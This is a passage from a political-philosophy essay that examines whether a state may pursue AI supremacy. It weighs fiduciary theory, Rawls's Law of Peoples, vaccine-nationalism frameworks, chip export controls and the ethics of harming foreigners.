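The most basic objection to the fiduciary theory is that states aren't much like trustees. Davis (2018), in *The Private Law State*, argues that theorists who borrow from private law, the law between private parties, face a dilemma. If they import its detailed rules, the rules fit badly, because a state has public responsibilities that no private trustee has. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2011 when it declined to apply ordinary trust law to make the federal government disclose information about funds it managed for the Jicarilla Apache Nation. If theorists import only general ideas such as loyalty, the ideas fit but settle very little. Davis asks whether a member of Congress is a fiduciary for the people who voted for her, everyone in her district, or the whole nation, and calling her a fiduciary doesn't tell us which.

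Fox-Decent and Criddle reply that they never claimed it could. Their theory rests mainly on principles against using and dominating people, which private law and international law both happen to express. This is a fair defense of their own view, but it doesn't help someone who argues for supremacy from loyalty alone. That argument borrows from private law the idea of a trustee with one beneficiary and assumes that the beneficiary is the citizenry. Davis's question shows that this assumption needs its own defense. If that defense appeals to the principles against using and dominating people, foreigners can appeal to them too.

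Trusteeship also has an ugly history. Luban (2018) recounts in *R2H and the Prospects For Peace* that European powers claimed to govern colonized peoples as trustees until those peoples were mature enough to govern themselves, and used this claim as cover for exploiting them. Davis has criticized fiduciary theory for helping to make colonialism look legitimate. A suspicious reader might expect the next empire to justify its rule by calling itself a "trustee of humanity".

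Luban replies that the model changes once every state is a trustee. Former colonies are now sovereign, so they have the same duties to outsiders as their former rulers, and nobody is a ward. Benvenisti adds that his version limits powerful states instead of licensing them to intervene, and that it gives foreigners a voice in decisions so that others don't decide what is good for them. McCrudden still sees a hint of paternalism in Benvenisti's question of whether clinging to old-fashioned sovereignty is in weak states' best interest.

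The reply is convincing for a world in which states can refuse each other's help. It would fail under AI supremacy, because one state could overrule all the others, making them wards again in practice. A government that sought supremacy and promised to act as humanity's trustee would be making much the same offer as the colonial powers did, though perhaps more sincerely. The people under its protection could not dismiss it if the promise turned out to be false.

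The remaining objection is that a government acting as trustee for both its own people and humanity would have divided loyalties. A lawyer can't represent both the buyer and the seller of a house, because whatever she gains for one she takes from the other. Citizens may reasonably wonder whose side such a government will take when a foreign power threatens them. The legal scholars Kimberley Trapp and Edmund Robinson made a related complaint that Fox-Decent and Criddle, in their treatment of war, pay too little attention to the tension between a state's security and the rights of foreigners.

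But trustees often have several beneficiaries. A will may leave the rent from a building to a widow for life and the building itself to her children. The trustee then has to be fair to all of them, even though the widow wants high rents now and the children want a new roof. Luban points out that many modern threats, including hackers' attacks on hospitals and power grids, are beyond any one state's control. A government often has to cooperate with foreigners to be loyal to its own people, so its loyalties to the two groups conflict less than the lawyer example suggests.

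When they do conflict, Fox-Decent and Criddle expect governments to balance them, as refugee and security detention law already requires. They propose that a state using force against an armed group in another country should be ready to show publicly that it chose the least harmful means available and that any harm to innocent civilians was no greater than strictly necessary to remove the threat. They note that the United States has used similar rules in fighting insurgents and terrorists, so this standard isn't hopelessly idealistic. A comparable standard for AI would require a government to explain why no less harmful policy would have kept its citizens safe.

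Such a standard doesn't settle every case. Suppose a government could spend six more months testing a powerful system, which would lower the risk of an accident abroad but raise the risk of a foreign attack on its own citizens by about the same amount. Benvenisti's minimal duties would let it favor its citizens once it had given the foreigners at risk a genuine hearing. Fox-Decent and Criddle's account would give it less freedom to do so if those foreigners were subject to its power, because it would then be their trustee too.

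## Rawls's society of peoples and its rivals

In *The Law of Peoples*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) asks what foreign policy a reasonably just liberal country should have. A government that finds trusteeship too demanding may prefer his answer, because he gives liberal countries only a limited duty to help poor ones and lets them keep nuclear weapons while dangerous regimes exist. But he also holds that a just country has no wish to dominate others, which is hard to reconcile with AI supremacy.

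### Peoples and states

Rawls chose the word "peoples" to avoid the traditional idea of a state, which is entitled to go to war for its own interests and to treat its inhabitants as it likes. He denies that any government has either power. A liberal people has a reasonably just democratic government that it controls, citizens who feel some sympathy for each other, and a moral character. He explains the moral character by distinguishing rational actors, which pursue their own aims effectively, from reasonable ones. A reasonable actor also offers others terms that it thinks they could accept as equals, and keeps to those terms even when it could gain by breaking them, provided the others keep to them too.

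States, as Rawls uses the word, can be rational without being reasonable. They worry constantly about their power, and they may want an empire, national glory or more economic strength than others. A people wants safety for its citizens, secure territory, free institutions, and respect from other peoples, which it is willing to return. It takes pride in its achievements, but this pride makes "no essential reference to their being superior or inferior to other peoples". By this standard, any people could share the American aim of keeping citizens safe from AI-enabled attack, but "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance is the aim of a state, unless safety requires it.

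Rawls describes five kinds of society:

- **Liberal peoples** are reasonably just democracies.
- **Decent peoples** aren't liberal democracies, but they are peaceful, respect basic human rights and consult every group in society before making decisions. Rawls's example is an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan.
- **Outlaw states** are willing to wage war for their own interests, or they violate human rights at home.
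- **Burdened societies** aren't aggressive, but they lack the political culture, skills or resources to govern themselves well.
- **Benevolent absolutisms** respect human rights but give their members no real say in government.

Liberal and decent peoples, which Rawls calls "well-ordered", make up the society of peoples.

### Choosing rules without knowing who is ahead

In his earlier book *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined representatives choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know whether the people they speak for are rich or poor, so they can't rig the principles in those people's favor. He calls this situation the original position. For foreign policy he uses it a second time, with representatives of whole peoples, who don't know how large, strong or economically developed their own people is. He thinks they would agree on eight principles:

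1. Peoples respect each other's freedom and independence.
2. They keep their treaties.
3. They are equals and take part in making the agreements that bind them.
4. They don't intervene in each other's affairs.
5. They may fight in self-defense but may not start a war for any other reason.
6. They honor human rights.
7. They observe limits on how they fight.
8. They help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government.

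Rawls took these principles from the history of international law, and the representatives mainly debate how to interpret them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* points out, he is much less of a reformer internationally than domestically.

The veil of ignorance would hide a people's position in AI from its representative. A representative who doesn't know whether she speaks for South Korea or Paraguay could agree that peoples may develop AI and keep what they earn from it, since her own people would lose little if they turned out to be among the slower ones. But she couldn't agree to let the leader acquire the power to overrule everyone else, because her people might then lose the independence she is there to protect. Rawls thinks no people would accept hardship just because another people gained more, so showing that one country's supremacy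 would do more good than harm in total isn't enough to justify it.

### What a leading people may keep

Suppose that Canada, clearly a liberal people, develops AI that doubles its income within ten years, while other peoples grow more slowly but still run their own affairs. Rawls would see no injustice in the gap itself. Like Miller, he thinks that a people that chose rapid growth owes nothing to one that preferred a quieter life. He goes further with an example of two internally just societies, in which the poorest people of one are worse off than the poorest of the other. Rawls says that if a transfer could help the poorer group and leave both societies just, the Law of Peoples is indifferent to whether it happens.

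Rawls can accept this because his duty of assistance is limited. Well-ordered peoples must help burdened societies until those societies can manage their own affairs under just or decent institutions. They owe no assistance after that, even if the society is still fairly poor. Rawls also doubts that a lack of money is usually the main problem. He observes that Japan has done well with few natural resources while Argentina has had serious difficulties with many, and he attributes such differences mostly to political culture.

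AI could make decent institutions, the target of Rawls's duty of assistance, more expensive to secure. If criminals can use AI to empty a government's accounts or forge its court records, a country may need good AI defenses to keep its institutions decent. The duty would then cover those defenses, but not an equal share of AI wealth.

Rawls also allows that inequality between peoples can be unjust because of how it affects relations among them. He assumes that rich countries won't monopolize markets or form cartels, and he says peoples would have to correct any unjustified effects of their trading arrangements. So Canada's wealth is acceptable only if other countries can trade with it on fair terms.

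Suppose Canada's lead grows until no other country can resist it, though Canadians never wanted this. Rawls has no rule against being strong, and his theory gives Canada's neighbors some reason to stay calm. He distinguishes a peace that rests on a balance of forces from one that rests on loyalty to shared principles. He says that firmly established democracies haven't fought each other since 1800, because peoples who are satisfied with what they have see nothing to fight about. If Canadians are such a people, other countries don't need to balance their power.

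Few countries could ask for that much trust. Rawls expects peace among democracies to be more secure the more fully each provides fair opportunities, a decent distribution of income, work for those who need it, health care for everyone and public financing of elections. The United States doesn't guarantee health care to everyone, and private donors pay for most of its election campaigns. In a 2023 lecture hosted by the American Academy in Berlin, Michael Doyle, whose research on peace among democracies Rawls relies on, asked whether Rawls's liberal peoples exist at all.

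Even a trustworthy leading country would have trouble knowing whether its terms were fair. On Rawls's view, terms are fair only if the other side could accept them as an equal, without pressure caused by its inferior position. When one country can overrule all the others, no one, including the leader, can easily tell agreement from submission. Canada could keep its better AI and the income from it, but to deal with other peoples as equals, it would probably have to help them regain the ability to refuse its terms.

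### Changing Kazanistan

Suppose Kazanistan, Rawls's imaginary example of a decent people, asks to buy Canada's AI. Kazanistan lets people of every faith worship but reserves some public offices for members of one religion, which Rawls allows a decent people to do. Many Canadians would call this unjust, and Rawls agrees that it is by liberal standards. But he holds that liberal peoples must tolerate decent ones, which means treating them as equal members of the society of peoples as well as not imposing sanctions on them. So Canada may not make the sale conditional on Kazanistan opening those offices to everyone. Rawls also thinks it unreasonable for a liberal government to subsidize other peoples as an incentive to liberalize, so Canada shouldn't offer a discount in return for a liberal constitution either.

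Canadian citizens may still criticize Kazanistan freely, and private donors may fund reformers there. A Canadian model could honestly tell a student in Kazanistan why liberals object to religious tests for office. It would be very different if Canada's government secretly tuned the model to turn students into liberals, because nobody in Kazanistan could see that the government was interfering or answer its arguments.

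Rawls's main reason for toleration is that peoples need to respect each other. Outside pressure breeds contempt on one side and resentment on the other, whereas a decent people may reform itself if others respect it. In his imagined Kazanistan, dissent has already led to important reforms in women's rights. *Beyond Democracy Promotion* reads Rawls as offering a gradual and cautious alternative to the kind of policy that some people invoked Kant to defend, including the Iraq War.

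A liberal can object that this respect leaves religious minorities with worse chances in life. The objection is strong, but AI supremacy makes acting on it less safe. Kazanistan can consider and reject a reform that an ordinary country recommends, but it would have good reason to treat a recommendation from a country it couldn't resist as an order.

Toleration also affects who should share in a lead in AI. Aschenbrenner hopes an alliance of democracies will hold a healthy lead, but Rawls draws the important line between well-ordered peoples and outlaw states. An alliance that treated Kazanistan as a threat merely because it isn't a democracy would wrong a people in good standing.

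### Nuclear weapons and outlaw states

The book's most useful passage for defenders of an AI lead is in its introduction. Rawls says liberal and decent peoples could effectively ban nuclear weapons among themselves, since they have no reason to fight each other. But as long as there are outlaw states, he says, "some nuclear weapons need to be retained", both to deter those states and to stop them from getting such weapons of their own and attacking well-behaved peoples with them. He leaves the methods to experts and treats whether anyone may ever use the weapons as a separate moral question.

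The second purpose, keeping such weapons from outlaw states, supports a lead better than the first, deterrence. A country can deter an attack without being ahead if it has enough weapons to retaliate. But if outlaw states are to have none, well-ordered peoples must have something those states lack. So if advanced AI is comparably dangerous, Rawls's reasoning allows well-ordered peoples to stay ahead of outlaw states and deny them the most dangerous systems, for example by refusing to sell them chips.

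But the passage supports a lead only for well-ordered peoples over outlaw states, and gives no people a reason to seek power over the rest. It also calls for only "some" nuclear weapons. A few hundred warheads can deter an invader without giving their owner control over other countries. Rawls wants outlaw states to join the society of peoples eventually, which would end the danger. Roberts, in *War and Peace in The Law of Peoples*, therefore reads his account of force as closer to Kant's hope for a peaceful federation than to Walzer's theory of just war. Like the liberal nationalist's argument from self-defense, Rawls's reasoning supports a lead only while the danger lasts.

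Rawls names no judge to decide which states are outlaws. He lets well-ordered peoples fight when they sincerely and reasonably believe that an outlaw state's expansionist policies seriously endanger them, so the threatened people makes the first judgment itself. But he also wants these peoples to form a common policy toward such regimes in a shared forum, within the United Nations or in separate alliances. An American claim that China is an outlaw state would be more credible if Japan, Canada and some decent peoples had examined the evidence and agreed.

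The Japan Times' *Japan's China engagement conundrum* (2020) opened a discussion of policy toward China with Rawls's categories. A state can be an "outlaw" in his sense because it is expansionist, or because it violates the human rights of a minority at home while threatening nobody abroad. China's mass detention of Uyghurs probably makes it an outlaw in the second sense, which could justify public condemnation, a refusal of economic benefits and, in severe cases, intervention. But the detention doesn't establish premise 2, which concerns the danger to American citizens.

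Rawls knew that democracies misjudge such threats, sometimes on purpose. He recalls that the United States overturned democracies in Chile, Guatemala and Iran, and that "the handy appeal to national security" helped to make weak countries look dangerous while economic interests operated behind the scenes. In discussing what a government may ask its citizens to fight for, he says that a liberal society itself becomes an outlaw state when it pursues wealth, power or empire. Selling more AI than anyone else would not make a country an outlaw state, but using AI weapons to take over a neighbor's mines would.

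Some critics think Rawls should have applied this suspicion to nuclear weapons. In *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism* (2013), Thomas Doyle argues that governments relying on these weapons to protect a liberal constitution have to violate parts of it, and that they both need and break international law. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, reports Doyle's later view that this incoherence makes liberal nuclear powers outlaw states. That seems too strong, because a government can act inconsistently without being aggressive. But a secret AI defense program could make the constitutional problem worse. If only a few officials knew what the system could do, voters would have no control over the system meant to protect their democracy.

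### Equality among people under the same laws

Nagel and Blake also confine the strongest demands of economic equality to a single state, but they appeal to the state's power to make people obey. Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, explains that Nagel considers inequality due to luck unjust only when it results from rules that a government forces people to follow and imposes in their name. A Swede must pay Swedish taxes, and parliament sets them in her name. This makes her partly responsible for their effects, so she may ask why the system leaves her poorer than her neighbor through no fault of her own. On this view, a Peruvian has no standing to ask because she isn't subject to Swedish law. Nagel still thinks everyone has human rights, as Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018) notes, but he thinks that economic and social rights apply only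 within states. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel question this limit in a reply titled *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, which means roughly "Is there no justice outside the state?"

Blake starts from autonomy, people's control over their own lives. According to *Patriotic Bias and Institutional Coercion* (Hoogvliet, 2011), Blake argues that a legal system limits autonomy by force and can justify this only if everyone subject to it could have consented. The worst-off citizens could consent only to a system that showed substantial concern for how their lives compare with other citizens' lives. The state owes this concern only to people under its laws.

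Both arguments explain why a government may spend its AI revenue on its own poor before trying to make foreigners equally rich. They give much less support to premise 4. Foreigners who have no claim to an equal share of the gains can still have a claim not to live at another government's mercy. Blake treats coercion as a threat to autonomy that always needs justifying, so his argument even gives foreigners a reason to object to AI supremacy.

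### One economy, many governments

The philosopher Charles Beitz thinks Rawls underestimates how much countries depend on each other. Rawls discusses two of Beitz's proposals. If countries didn't trade, Beitz would have resource-rich countries share with those that had too few resources to support just institutions. Since they do trade, he thinks that they belong to one system of cooperation and that a principle like the one Rawls applies to wealth within a country should apply worldwide. Pogge has proposed that each society pay a levy into a fund for the world's poor.

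Rawls replies that political culture matters more than resources, and that a principle of equality without a cutoff would tax hard-working peoples forever. He concedes that a principle with a cutoff might be much like his own duty of assistance.

His second reply is as strong for AI as for anything else, but the first is weaker. Good universities and honest courts help a country to lead in AI, but the leading companies also depend on Dutch machines, factories in Taiwan and text written by people all over the world. A well-governed country that starts late may be unable to buy enough chips at a price it can afford. That gives it some claim to fair access, though hardly to equal wealth.

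Buchanan objects that Rawls treats peoples as more self-sufficient than they are and overlooks the global basic structure, the rules of trade, finance and property that affect people's lives everywhere. A defender of Rawls might answer that people around the world disagree too deeply about fairness to agree on how to reform these rules. Buchanan replies, as Miklós recounts, that citizens of a single democracy also disagree deeply about fair distribution, and that ideas of fair distribution already appear in international agreements, including treaties on outer space and Antarctica. Buchanan's objection is a little unfair, since Rawls does speak of a basic structure of the society of peoples. But Rawls mostly assumes that nobody will monopolize the world market, and AI might make such a monopoly possible.

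### When a country runs on another country's models

Suppose Ghana's government uses American AI models to assess taxes, award disability benefits and schedule operations, and no other supplier can do the work. The US government then orders American companies to cut off any government that buys Chinese telecommunications equipment. Ghana's parliament can refuse to comply, but its hospitals would soon be unable to schedule operations reliably.

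For Beitz and Buchanan, this would be enough to create duties of fairness, because rules made in Washington would affect the prospects of nearly everyone in Ghana. On Blake's view, whether such duties arise depends on how much freedom Ghana has left, and a threat to close its hospitals comes close to coercion. Hoogvliet, who extends Blake's argument to the world economy, thinks foreigners under coercive global institutions are entitled to some concern for equality, though compatriots are entitled to more because their own state coerces them more severely. If so, Washington's duties to Ghanaians would grow as Ghana's alternatives disappeared.

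Nagel's view is harder to apply. Washington is setting conditions for its customers, and it isn't acting in Ghanaians' name or telling them they have a duty to obey. So even complete dependence might give them no claim to equality. Strangely, this means a government could avoid obligations to foreigners by ruling them through threats rather than law. Nagel can answer that endangering patients violates rights everyone has. That would rule out the worst threats, but it would still let Washington use Ghana's dependence to get one-sided terms for decades. Miklosi argues that Nagel's own account of legitimate authority should have led him to apply justice to the state system as a whole.

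The leading country would come much closer to meeting Nagel's condition if it enforced AI safety rules everywhere, as Aschenbrenner expects America to do, and told Ghanaians to obey because the rules protect them too. Ghanaians could then ask why the arrangement left them so much poorer than Americans. A government that sought supremacy for its own citizens' sake could therefore come to owe foreigners some of the equality that, in Nagel's view, it had previously owed only to its citizens.

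## Keeping the benefits of AI at home

Premise 4, that the duty to protect citizens outweighs the disadvantages and risks to foreigners, is easiest to defend when foreigners only miss out on something good. Suppose Norway has an AI-designed cancer drug and treats Norwegians first. A Ghanaian patient who has to wait is no worse off than before anyone invented the drug, so Norway breaches at most a positive duty to help her. Norwegians may also have paid for the research through their taxes, and people who pay for something usually expect to get it first.

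But letting Norwegians go first doesn't settle how much they may take before anyone else gets a share. Governments faced this problem when vaccines were scarce during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### How much vaccine a country may keep

Canada took out options on more than ten COVID-19 vaccine doses per resident, partly because nobody knew which vaccines would work. India and the United States temporarily restricted exports. Twelve philosophers and bioethicists, including Ezekiel Emanuel and Allen Buchanan, proposed a limit on such policies in *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021).

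Under the "fair priority for residents" framework, a government that takes reasonable precautions, such as masks and air filters, may keep only the vaccine doses it still needs to hold deaths among its residents to a noncrisis level, defined as the number of deaths in a bad flu season. It must then do its part in sharing doses with countries where more people are dying. Flu killed about 60,000 Americans in the winter of 2017–18, or 0.2 in every thousand, and the government didn't close schools or restrict travel.

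The reasoning is that only an unusual danger justifies closing schools, and a danger that large also justifies putting one's own people first. Once the danger has passed, residents' interest in eating out without masks can't outweigh foreigners' interest in staying alive. By mid-July 2021, almost 200,000 of Peru's 32.5 million people had died of COVID-19, about six in every thousand. On this view, it would have been wrong for Britain to wait until British life was fully normal again before sending Peru any vaccine.

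Emanuel and colleagues reply to the objection that taxpayers had paid for the vaccines. They argue that the countries that paid already get company profits and first place in line, and that wealth shouldn't decide who receives something lifesaving. Hospitals don't give scarce livers to the patients who donate most to liver research. Other countries also contributed, including Chile, which supplies a compound from the quillay tree that several candidate vaccines used.

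These replies work well for lifesaving goods but much less well for luxuries. If Norway's AI companies earn large profits from video games, Norwegians may spend the tax revenue on themselves without having to justify giving none of it to Peruvians.

### Criticism from nationalists and cosmopolitans

Lie and Franklin Miller (2021), in *Allocating a COVID-19 Vaccine*, argue that governments have a right and a duty to secure vaccine for their own citizens first. They were criticizing a proposal by Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020), which would have taken all countries through the same phases of vaccination at about the same time. Lie and Miller point out that only national governments can raise enough money for the research, and that voters who took the financial risk will expect early access.

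Lie and Miller also cite the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when rich countries bought enough vaccine for their whole populations. These countries offered the surplus to poor countries only after finding that they didn't urgently need it themselves, and by then it was almost useless. Even Norway, which often speaks of global solidarity, covered all its own people first. Lie and Miller infer that plans which ignore national priority will fail. But their example also shows that a country promising to share "afterwards" may share too late, which is a good reason to set a threshold in advance.

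Another nationalist complaint is that the framework counts only deaths. *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?* notes that pandemic measures also led to unemployment, hunger and children dropping out of school. Emanuel and colleagues answer that death is irreversible and easier to measure in a crisis, and that once a country's deaths fall to flu levels, it can safely reopen its schools and most of its economy.

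Other critics think countries should give their own citizens less priority, or even put foreigners first. In *Global Interdependence, Just Vaccine Allocation, and Compensatory Justice*, Fredette (2025) argues that rich countries are more like someone who helped to deepen the pond in which a child is drowning than a passerby who happens to see the child. They have profited from colonialism and unfair trade, contributed most to climate change, and hired away doctors whom poorer countries trained. He concludes that a just distribution of vaccines may have to put people in poorer countries first. The principle is sound, although it is hard to prove how much any rich country contributed to a particular epidemic. It could be easier to apply to AI if investigators can trace an attack to a model that a particular country's companies built.

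### A scarce drug and a scarce data center

Suppose four countries have 50 million people each, and a new lung infection kills 60,000 people a year in each. An AI system in country A designs a drug that prevents the infection. A country can reduce deaths to a noncrisis level of 0.2 per thousand, or 10,000 a year, by giving the drug to the five million people most at risk.

If A's factories produce 20 million courses in the first year, A may keep five million of them. Keeping the other 15 million might prevent another 3,000 deaths in A and spare many people a week in bed, but sending them to the other three countries would prevent 150,000 deaths there. A government that kept them would be treating one citizen's life as worth more than the lives of 50 foreigners.

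Now suppose the factories can produce only five million courses. The framework lets A keep them all, saving 50,000 lives. But if half of the preventable deaths in each country are among its frailest 1.25 million people, dividing the courses equally among the four countries and treating those people first would save 100,000. Cosmopolitans will find it hard to accept that A may keep every course. Emanuel and colleagues can answer that a government's legitimacy depends partly on protecting its residents' basic interests, and that A is still in an emergency.

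Scarce computing capacity raises similar questions. Suppose country A has 100,000 AI chips and needs 30,000 of them to repair hospital software quickly enough to keep cyberattacks at their usual level. It rents out the rest to film studios and advertisers. If criminals are shutting down hospitals in country B, and 10,000 chips would be enough to stop them, A should make that many available to B. This is less of a sacrifice than giving away a drug, because A gets the chips back afterwards.

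The framework expects reasonable precautions, so A couldn't claim more chips just because its hospitals had neglected to keep backups. But if its hospitals were safe only because they had disconnected from the internet, A could keep enough chips to let them reconnect. Emanuel and colleagues similarly allow countries that held down COVID-19 deaths with harsh lockdowns to vaccinate enough people to lift the lockdowns.

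The hardest part of the comparison is finding an equivalent of the flu season. The framework calls for a standard that ordinary people can understand, that governments can justify to them, and that officials can apply quickly with imperfect data. The number of days that hospitals lost to cyberattacks in previous years would work fairly well, but "national security" would be far too vague.

### The 400-year vitamin

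David Miller uses a different threshold, on which justice between countries requires that everyone have enough for a decent life, but not that everyone have the same. Holtug (2011), in *The Cosmopolitan Strikes Back*, objects that this shows too little concern for the world's worse off. In his example, one society discovers vitamins that let people live for 400 years. It could easily share them, but refuses because people elsewhere already have good lives of ordinary length. Holtug thinks this refusal would be unjust, but Miller's view seems to allow it.

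Miller doesn't defend the refusal. He replies that ideas about human needs depend on a shared understanding of what a human life is like, including how long it usually lasts. People who lived for 400 years would lead entirely different lives from ours, not just have more time to enjoy themselves. Their existence could therefore change what counts as a decent life on both sides of the border. Foreigners without the vitamins might then have less than enough, and the refusal would be unjust for that reason, not because of the inequality itself.

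The reply works for 400 years but not for smaller gains. If the vitamins added only ten years to people's lives, nobody would have to rethink what a human life is, so foreigners would apparently have no claim of justice to the vitamins. But ten years is a great deal to deny people when sharing would cost almost nothing. Miller could still call the refusal to share selfish, though Holtug would want to say more.

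"Transformative AI", meaning AI that changes life about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would be a discovery of this kind if it produced something like Holtug's vitamins. Miller expects advances in biotechnology to change how people understand human life over the next century or so. AI that only doubled incomes in the leading country wouldn't qualify, since Miller accepts large differences in wealth.

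AI could also raise the minimum people need for a decent life more slowly, as literacy did. A medieval farmer could get by without reading, but today someone who can't read has trouble finding work or following a doctor's instructions. If schools, clinics and employers come to assume that everyone has an AI tutor or adviser, people without one will have less than enough. On Miller's view they would then be entitled to access, though not necessarily to the best models. Providing that access would cost more than sharing vitamins does in Holtug's example, because every use of AI takes chips and electricity.

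Inequality in AI may also matter for reasons other than justice. In *Against global egalitarianism*, Miller (2005) argues that the main such reason to worry about a radically unequal world is that it is likely to make power unequal. A country can increase that inequality of power by controlling what others may buy and build.

### Stopping others from buying or building

A baker who keeps her bread for her own family is withholding it from you. If she also stops the baker across the street from selling to you, she is interfering with someone else's trade, and she needs a better reason for that.

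The United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Biden administration went further in January 2025 with a rule that would have set tiered license requirements worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule, and formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026.

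The replacement deals with a loophole, described in McQue (2026), *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, that let Chinese companies use advanced American chips remotely without buying them. Sellers now need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licenses, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the commerce secretary has wide discretion over which buyers will need more safeguards.

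The rule not only withholds chips but also restricts what foreign owners do with the chips they already have. A Singaporean company, for example, needs Washington's permission to rent a willing Chinese customer a large amount of computing on its American chips. American officials can say that buyers knew the chips came with conditions, though this condition is new.

The security case for such controls is serious. A cancer drug does much the same thing for everyone who takes it, but the same chips can be used to design a drug or to train a system that breaks into power grids. Nobody has a positive duty to equip an aggressor, and Rawls would let well-ordered peoples stop outlaw states from getting nuclear weapons. A model trained on rented chips can be just as dangerous as one trained on purchased chips, and a ban on sales to China achieves little if buyers in other countries can pass the chips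 on. If China's government is a grave threat, the new rule is a reasonable way to close these gaps.

But this case justifies denying China only what would make it more dangerous. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of a wider effort to limit Chinese companies' computing for military and civilian purposes, in a struggle that is both economic and military. Self-defense cannot justify keeping better software from a rival's hospitals. Military and civilian uses are hard to separate because the same chips serve both, so some civilian losses may be unavoidable. Washington should still reduce them where it can, for example by licensing rented computing when inspectors can check what customers use it for.

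Indonesia is different because nobody suspects it of planning an attack. A license requirement is defensible if Indonesian buyers who can show that the chips will stay in the country actually get licenses. But companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the sale, so an American company could find it easier than an Indonesian one to build a data center in Jakarta. Officials may have good reason to think American companies are easier to supervise, but the exemption pushes Indonesians toward renting AI from foreigners instead of building their own.

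### Access that can end overnight

China may push its foreign customers in the same direction. In October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Prohibited exports would include core technologies of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the government could also restrict exports of models with at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

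In its 2025 plan, China's government called AI an international public good. It can still believe this and restrict the most dangerous systems. But according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying models overseas and leaves out access through programming interfaces, which let a customer's software use a model that stays on the supplier's computers. A Kenyan bank could therefore rent a leading Chinese model even if it couldn't get a copy. The difference has a security justification, because a supplier can cut off a criminal who rents a model but can't take back a copy, although it can cut off the bank just as easily.

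In June 2026, Chan reports, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to make such a cutoff by barring foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The restrictions were temporary. Taken literally, the request would have covered an Indian nurse who lives and pays taxes in Texas. The vaccine framework would treat her like her American neighbors because it gives priority to residents, regardless of citizenship.

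Once customers have come to rely on a service, ending their access is worse than never having offered it. Suppose the Kenyan bank dismissed its fraud investigators because a foreign supplier promised a cheaper service. If the supplier's government then cuts the service off, the bank is worse off than if it had never signed up. Similarly, a surgeon who is free to turn down a new patient may not walk out in the middle of an operation. Unless there is an emergency, a government that has encouraged foreigners to depend on its AI owes them at least enough notice to find a replacement.

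### Pooling the benefits

China's 2025 plan and Aschenbrenner's essay propose sharing some of the benefits of AI, and a United Nations advisory body proposed a global fund for AI in 2024. All three proposals would depend heavily on how much the leading countries chose to give.

COVAX, the international partnership for buying and distributing COVID-19 vaccines, shows how a more definite scheme could work. Lie and Miller write that richer countries paid in advance for enough doses to cover up to 20 percent of their people, and donors were to do the same for 92 poorer countries. Because COVAX backed several vaccines, no member lost everything if one failed. But when Lie and Miller were writing, donors had given only about $1.8 billion of the $5 billion or more it needed, and rich countries could also make their own deals with companies.

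Countries could set up a similar pool for AI by paying in advance for computing time from suppliers in several countries. Each member would get a guaranteed share, and donors would pay for the poorest members. This would protect members if one government cut off its foreign customers, so Japan and Brazil would have selfish reasons to join. The leading country would have much less reason to join, and the United States at first refused to join COVAX. If the leader stayed out and promised to share whatever it had left over, other countries would have good reason to doubt that promise, given what happened with the swine flu vaccine.

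## Harming foreigners or putting them at risk

Premise 4, that the duty to protect citizens outweighs the costs and risks to foreigners, is much harder to defend when a policy harms people abroad than when it merely fails to help them. A Ghanaian who has to wait for a Norwegian cancer drug is no worse off than if Norway had never invented it. But if a Norwegian AI project accidentally releases a virus that kills her, the project has harmed her.

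### Rescuing a compatriot and diverting a danger

Suppose criminals are about to shut down two hospitals, one in Rotterdam and one in Izmir, and a Dutch security engineer has time to protect only one. Few people would blame her for choosing Rotterdam. Now suppose the criminals are attacking only the Rotterdam hospital, and she can save it only by redirecting the attack to the one in Izmir. Most people think it would be wrong for her to do that, even though in both cases the Dutch hospital stays open and the Turkish one closes.

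If the engineer protects Rotterdam first, the patients in Izmir are no worse off than they would have been without her, but if she redirects the attack, she endangers patients who would otherwise have been safe. Philosophers usually hold that partiality may settle whom people help but gives them little license to harm anyone. Even David Miller, who defends national partiality, agrees. Jeremy Davis quotes him in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* as saying that he wouldn't switch a runaway trolley from a track where it would hit a compatriot to one where it would hit a foreigner. Goodin's legal examples also fit this view, since states often have to take more care not to harm foreigners than not to harm their own citizens.

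Hardly anyone thinks that harming people is always wrong. Many would divert a runaway trolley that was about to kill five people onto a track where it would kill one. Philosophers disagree about whether shared nationality can help justify harming someone, as saving more lives can. Those who think special ties can do this mostly argue from war, which most people think is sometimes justified even though armies knowingly kill innocent people to protect their own side.

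### Killing for the sake of loved ones

Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2013), argues that duties to people we love can justify killing some people who have done nothing to lose their right to life. He starts with a meteor that is about to kill five strangers. A woman can divert the meteor with a missile, but the meteor will then kill a bystander. Lazar thinks she ought to divert it. Next he imagines two meteors, one heading for five strangers and the other for the woman's daughter. She has only one missile, and whichever meteor she diverts will land harmlessly in a field. He thinks she ought to save her daughter.

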